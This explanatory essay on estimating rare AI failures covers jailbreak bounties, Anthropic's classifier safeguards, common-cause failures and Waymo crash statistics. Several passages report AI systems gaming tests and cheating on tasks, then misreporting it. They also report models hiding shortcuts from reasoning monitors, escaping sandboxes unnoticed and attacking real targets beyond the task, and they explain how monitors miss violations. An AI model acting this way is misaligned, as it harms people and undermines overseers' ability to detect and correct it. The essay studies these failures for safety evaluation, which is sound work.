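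Airliners fly anyway because engineers have evidence besides testing. Suppose their study of a program's design makes them 90% sure that it meets the billion-hour target, and they then run it for 10,000 hours without a failure. How much this adds to their confidence depends on the kind of flaw they were worried about. If it was one that would cause a failure every 1,000 hours, the program had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing the test with that flaw, so they can nearly rule it out. If it was one that would cause a failure every ten million hours, the program would very probably have passed with or without it, and they are still only about 90% sure. Testing can quickly rule out flaws that cause frequent failures, but it barely changes engineers' confidence about flaws that cause rare ones.

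For conventional software, that earlier confidence comes from a detailed understanding of the system, which a chatbot's developers lack. Bloomfield and Rushby regard testing alone as insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. Developers can draw on experience with earlier models, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next.

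Chatbots are cheaper and quicker to test than aircraft. At a tenth of a cent each, three billion automated tests would cost $3 million, and many computers can run them at once. But someone then has to mark three billion answers. An automated marker that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms, and one that misses a tenth of the bad answers would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

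### Forecasting from the most failure-prone inputs

The rule of three treats every test as a pass or a fail, but a chatbot that refuses a request may have been very close to answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used how close a model came to failing to predict failures in sets of requests far larger than the ones they tested.

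Jones and colleagues define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model, given that request, produces the unwanted behaviour. Developers can estimate it by sending the same request many times. If the unwanted behaviour is writing a particular sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. As the number of requests grows, the largest elicitation probability among them rises, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way.

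Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. In practice they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns this curve into a straight line when they plot it against log n. They fit the line to the ten requests with the highest scores and extend it.

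Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above one in 100 million of eliciting a failure, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, as the requests become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving with each further factor of ten, one request in 10,000 will elicit a failure at least 1% of the time, one in 100,000 at least 10%, and one in a million about 32%. A tester who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests once each would very probably see no failures.

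The main experiment covered instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and checked them against groups of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true figure. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

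The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of the probabilities were so small, though, that the forecasts still missed by less than 0.02 on average. Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A smaller test used repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is closer to real misuse. In three out of four cases, the method correctly predicted when some request would succeed more than half the time.

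These results show that a developer can learn about rare failures before seeing one. Unlike the rule of three, the method doesn't give a bound, because its forecasts come without a measure of uncertainty, and ten data points from a different test set can give a different line. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts.

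### When real requests differ from the tests

The rule of three also requires test requests to be a random sample of the requests the system will receive. Suppose a developer runs a million tests in English without a failure. The rule would put the failure rate below three in a million. But if one real request in 1,000 is in a language in which the chatbot fails 5% of the time, the true rate is at least 50 in a million. More failure-free tests in English would lower the bound, moving it further from the true rate.

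One remedy is to test on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers replayed past conversations with a new model in place of the old one to predict how often it would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, these predictions were more accurate than estimates based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. The results are promising, but there were few cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic.

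Attackers are a harder case because their requests are not a random sample. The security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran a public competition to break AI agents, in which about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. But the next attacker can copy a method that worked and succeed far more often.

Testers can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

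Another way to test is to limit attackers to a fixed number of tries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's 2026 results for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure could be higher or lower, but the 2.3% applies only to attackers who stop after 15.

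### Models that recognise a test

A test with realistic requests can also mislead if the model picks up signs that it is being tested and responds differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

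That figure greatly weakens the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model passed all 3,000 such tests, but in about 2,880 of them it had considered that it might be under test. Only the other 120 show how it acts when the idea doesn't come up, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. Even those 120 are doubtful, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point when comparing how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use.

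The calculation is a worst case because it gives no weight to the other 2,880 tests. A model may behave the same way even if it suspects it is being tested. That suspicion also doesn't always mean the test is artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by the simulated surroundings. If the task itself looks like a test, it will look like one in real use too, so the result may still apply there.

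The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a model may behave worse rather than better when it detects a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, and that their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones.

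The models respected the warnings in 61% of attempts in which they identified the test's true purpose, but in only 23% of those in which they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. Presumably a model that takes a warning for a trick treats ignoring it as the correct response. Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models and could match tests to real cases only roughly. OpenAI adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them even though it got their rates wrong.

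A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less trust in that case, because it may depend on signs of a simulation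 that real users won't give.

Better tests should help. In OpenAI's study, models mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, against 0.018% of real traffic. The rate in replayed conversations was much closer to that of real traffic. For AI agents, though, another model has to simulate the replies of files and programs, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation. The company also uses AI auditors that keep changing a task until a model misbehaves. They can find failures that no fixed test would, but they don't measure how often those failures will happen.

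Some evaluators have judged their results too unreliable to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

### Two recent sets of rates

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security reported the figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

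The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be luck, even if Anthropic ran only 100 scenarios per model. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means almost nothing, because it would take about 60,000 scenarios per model to make it statistically significant. Even 3.1% is not a low rate for an agent that often faces situations like those tested. If each one carries the same independent risk, the chance that the agent has crossed at least one boundary reaches about 50% after 22 of them.

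The rate applies only when the sandbox has a hole, so the danger in practice also depends on how often real sandboxes have one. The model also mentioned that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic rates the overall risk from the model as low, based on much more than this test.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports its models' awareness of being tested but hardly estimates the effect. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity judged that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The objection seems right, because nobody can tell whether 3.1% is too high or too low without knowing whether those choices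 were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

Gray Swan's figures measure how often an AI agent cheats on a task, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated 4.1% of the time, as did Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself and publishes the results, so they don't depend on a developer's account of its own model.

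With only 25 scenarios, a rate of 0.8% must come from running each scenario many times. Repetition gives a precise figure for those 25 situations but little information about others. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything agents do, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat in up to 11% of other situations. The sample isn't random, because Gray Swan chose situations that offer a chance to cheat. The figures are good for comparing models, and a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% would probably remain with different scenarios. They don't show how often an agent will cheat in a week of ordinary work.

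TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan's target for the cheating rate is "very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 4.1% of the time would cheat about twice a day if it had 50 chances a day.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how much of it testers detect. UK AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI looked for cheating with another AI model and manual review, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If one of the models had completed all 475 runs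 with no detected cheating, the rule of three would have put its rate below about 0.6%, but only for cheating that the monitor could recognise.

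## Experiments on safeguards that work some of the time

A developer who can't show that failures are rare enough can still add safeguards and measure how many failures they prevent. Anthropic has done this with Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop a chatbot from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How Anthropic trained its filters

Each filter is a language model that judges whether text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the first ones. The company wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. The chatbot may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without the usual refusals then wrote questions and answers for every category on the list. Software translated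 these, reworded them or put them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an AI attacker wrote more. Anthropic trained the filters on all this material and on a large collection of harmless conversations, which taught them what to let through.

One filter checks the user's question, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

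Anthropic made the first version of its safeguard very cautious, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine described attacks that got that much detail on more than six questions.

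One report seemed at first to have succeeded completely, but the apparent success came from a fault in the software around the filters. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens to the user after a filter had flagged the answer, which even a perfect filter would not have prevented.

Testers spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that similar testers would need at least about 1,600 hours on average to find one. That is less than a year's work for one person, and a hostile government could hire hundreds of people.

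### From 86% to 4.4%

Because few people would use a chatbot that refused 44% of requests, Sharma and colleagues built a new version to block chemical-weapons information that was less cautious and needed less computing power. They tested it with thousands of attempts on ten questions, combining known and new jailbreak techniques, and discarded any attempt that failed against a model that doesn't refuse requests. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques the filters had not been trained on. An attempt counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

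About 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had only its trained refusals, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the filters were added. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for the public, gives the exact figure as 4.4%, though it describes a test of 10,000 prompts. By either figure, the filters stopped about 19 of every 20 attempts that would otherwise have worked.

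The filters also had drawbacks. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemistry students. Running the filters added 23.7% to the computing the chatbot needed.

The 4.4% figure depends on which attempts were tested. Sharma and colleagues set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attempts in their dataset as possible without too many wrong refusals, which may make the filters look slightly better than they are. The attempts were also a fixed list, while a human attacker can learn from each refusal.

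In February 2025 Anthropic put a chatbot with such filters online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who tried spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

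Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal service it can fix them, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, though no developer can fix the safeguards on copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

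For someone planning a weapon, the contest result matters more than the 4.4%, because the filters stop few requests from anyone who finds or learns a universal jailbreak.

### Cheaper filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in Anthropic's 2025 filters and tests three replacements meant to use less computation and block more attacks. The main change was to have one filter read the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The last design begins with a probe, a small calculation on the chatbot's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already produced that activity. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger filter.

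Paid testers tried to get each design to answer eight questions. The table shows the number of serious jailbreaks, defined as those that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost, compared with the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers (2025) | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
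| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Probe first, stronger filter if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

The last design clearly costs less. When Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of real traffic, it would have refused only 0.05% of requests. The evidence that it is safer is weaker. If it were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions and the payments to testers also changed between some of the trials.

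The results also depended on the attackers' skill. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but expert attackers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers' result therefore supports claims only about attackers of roughly their ability.

### When two safeguards share a weakness

Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of their testers' prompts to measure how much each layer of protection added. With trained refusals alone, 14% of the attempts succeeded. The filter on questions reduced this to 2%, and both filters together reduced it to 0.5%. Engineers call this layering of safeguards defence in depth. People often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

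How often safeguards fail together depends on why each one fails. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the second filter misses 10% of what gets past the first, so 1% of attacks get through both. Now suppose half of each filter's misses come from a shared weakness, such as a language that neither filter handles well. The attacks that exploit it make up 5% of all attacks, and they all get through. A few others get past both filters by chance, so about 5.3% of attacks get through in total. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

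More generally, let m be the share of attacks that each filter misses, and s the share that defeats every filter for the same reason. If the other misses are independent, the share that gets past n filters is

s + (1 − s) × ((m − s)/(1 − s))ⁿ

For filters that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Share of each filter's misses with a common cause | Attacks that pass two filters | Attacks that pass three filters |
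|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One in ten | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When half the misses have a common cause, adding a third filter, or even a tenth, hardly helps. The developer would do better to find and fix that cause.

Separately written versions of a program can share weaknesses too. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than if their failures had been independent.

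Cunningham and colleagues looked for the same effect in AI filters by comparing how different filters scored about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers. Two ordinary filters, both language models, tended to agree about which exchanges were suspicious, and the probe agreed with them less. Combining the two ordinary filters improved the results slightly, while combining the probe with one of them let the fewest attacks through. The researchers chose how much weight to give each filter using the same attempts on which they measured the result, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well. This is good evidence that adding a different kind of safeguard helps more than adding another of the same kind. However, the probe and the filters were trained using the same constitution, so all of them may miss a dangerous substance that the constitution leaves out.

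Assuming independence can also make an attacker's task look harder than it is. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much the filters would hinder someone who needed help with every step of a long process. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption because one method works at every step. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, and the estimate is reasonable only for attackers who haven't found such a jailbreak.

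Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether methods for training models to behave well share weaknesses. They noted that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. They then judged seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a model that pretends during training to have the goals its developers want.

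Three of the methods train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker model. They are easy to add to current training and take few extra resources, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Two other methods, debate between two AIs in front of a human judge and adjusting the concepts represented inside a model, have mostly different weaknesses. But six of the seven methods are vulnerable if models apply their training in dangerous ways to new situations.

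Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition yet seldom fail together. The analysis also omits monitoring and testing, which developers use alongside training. Even so, arithmetic supports one of its conclusions, that a less reliable method with different weaknesses can be the better addition. Suppose a developer has a filter that misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second filter that independently misses 30% lets 3% of attacks through. Adding one that misses only 10% lets 5.3% through if half its misses come from a weakness it shares with the first filter and the rest are independent.

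### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Safeguards can also make failures harder to see. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that one of its leading models often wrote openly in its reasoning that it meant to cheat on a task. A second, ordinary model was very effective at spotting the cheating by reading this reasoning. A developer might be tempted to penalise the model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

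Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well on a task without doing what the developers wanted. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As it went on, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

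Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and did not mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, it took 126 in the same number of tasks at the end and did not mention 46. The penalty reduced the telltale words, so a monitor that searched for them would have shown a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned.

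Google has some evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. One small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a leading model. Dragan and Popa use the experiment to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same report, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that Google avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal. Google therefore gives up one way of reducing shortcuts to keep being able to detect them.

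### What monitors can see

Developers use monitors to catch what training and filters miss. A monitor is usually another AI model that watches an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can stop the agent or alert a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from this kind of evidence, and warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A companion report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

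Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model has to write its reasoning down, because a monitor can't read a plan that the model never wrote. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's measurements. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier models managed only problems that would take those students about 6 minutes.

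Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in specified ways. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. UK AISI found that even recent models struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. These tests gave the models explicit instructions, and the models may behave very differently in ordinary use.

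OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misbehaviour warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may well be a real improvement, but if the warnings depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could have the same explanation as Google's 61%.

A model's reasoning can leave out important facts even when nobody has asked it to. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

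Monitoring a model's actions avoids that problem but still misses some escapes. UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so if it refused as often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The institute had switched off the model's other safeguards for the test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, perhaps because there was more to notice. A developer could therefore combine a monitor with a stronger sandbox, so that an agent has to do more to escape and is more likely to get caught.

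In another UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations and did worse when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. It missed 19% of violations with the record of actions alone and 51% with the full reasoning added, according to Exame. The published account does not explain the difference or give the number of records, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports other research suggesting that monitors can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue. Exame also mentions experiments in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

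The two Astra models may have shared blind spots. UK AISI warns that models from the same family may fail in similar ways, which would be a common-cause failure between an agent and its monitor. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company would remove some shared weaknesses, but the developer would have to show that company the reasoning.

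Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, hope to monitor models without relying on what they write. Anthropic's probe, a simple example, let only about 1.4% of attacks succeed on the 7,000 recorded exchanges. Anthropic had plenty of labelled weapons questions to train it on. A probe for secret plans would be much harder to build, because researchers would need examples in which they already knew that a model had one. Training a model to satisfy such a probe could also repeat Google's mistake, this time in the model's internal representations. Dung and Mai worry that this kind of training might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

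In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining how models work had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were proving more practical, and some of the monitors on Anthropic's products are already based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

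## What records of systems in use show

Once a system is in use, its developer can count what goes wrong. The users are real, so nobody has to guess what they will ask for, and the system has less reason to suspect it is being tested. Use also lasts longer than tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, points out that some behaviour appears only over time, for example after many exchanges or conflicting instructions. Real use can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. When OpenAI had AI models review millions of conversations, the models found some misbehaviour that users seemed not to have noticed.

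Records of use have weaknesses that tests don't. They include only the failures someone notices, and nobody controls which situations come up. The evidence also arrives too late to justify the release. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much people used the system, as well as how often it failed. Driverless cars have the best records of this kind, because one company publishes its crashes and its mileage.

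### How many miles would be enough

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, used the rule of three to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

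That is the easiest case, because even cars exactly as safe as human drivers would very probably have some deaths over that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that their death rate was lower, and the test would still fail to show it half the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars.

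Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars did no worse than people. But the safety engineer Martyn Thomas, discussing the RAND figures on a mailing list, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, anticipated most of the later arguments about Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

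### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
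| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts with the Poisson method, a standard method for rare events that Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The human figures come from police records and estimates of local mileage. Waymo excludes freeways from these figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

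The choice of comparison affects the measured reduction in crashes more than luck does. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90% in one city and 71% in the other. If Waymo's San Francisco rate were compared with the human rate in Phoenix, the reduction would be 66%.

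Some of the city figures also rest on very few crashes. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so Waymo's cars are very probably safer there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

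An independent study also found that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer crashes than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car operators have to report even light scrapes, which most people would never mention to the police, so IIHS researchers read the operators' descriptions and kept the 22% of crashes that a person would probably have reported. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and compares them with a human record covering 222 billion miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (60% to 76% allowing for chance). For injury crashes alone, the IIHS reduction was 81%, according to ConsumerAffairs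 (2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

### Criticisms of the comparison

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the comparison may therefore not show how the cars would do against a sober, attentive driver. Waymo agrees that comparing its cars with such drivers would be useful but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. If we excluded half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer.

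Waymo's cars also drive on easier roads in some respects. Half of their crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes hurt fewer people. Waymo's adjustment for location accounts for some of this, but it can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages.

Driverless cars often have nobody inside who could be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. In a sample of 167 of the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and the ratio between those two injury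 rates held, Waymo would have had roughly 50% more injury crashes, and its reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbags are also down 82%.

None of these objections comes close to accounting for the difference. Waymo can fairly claim that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

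The record on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in their calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and a single one would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its lower rate of serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely.

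Waymo gathered these miles by running a taxi service, so the public shared the risk while the company collected the evidence. Waymo had to justify releasing the cars without that evidence.

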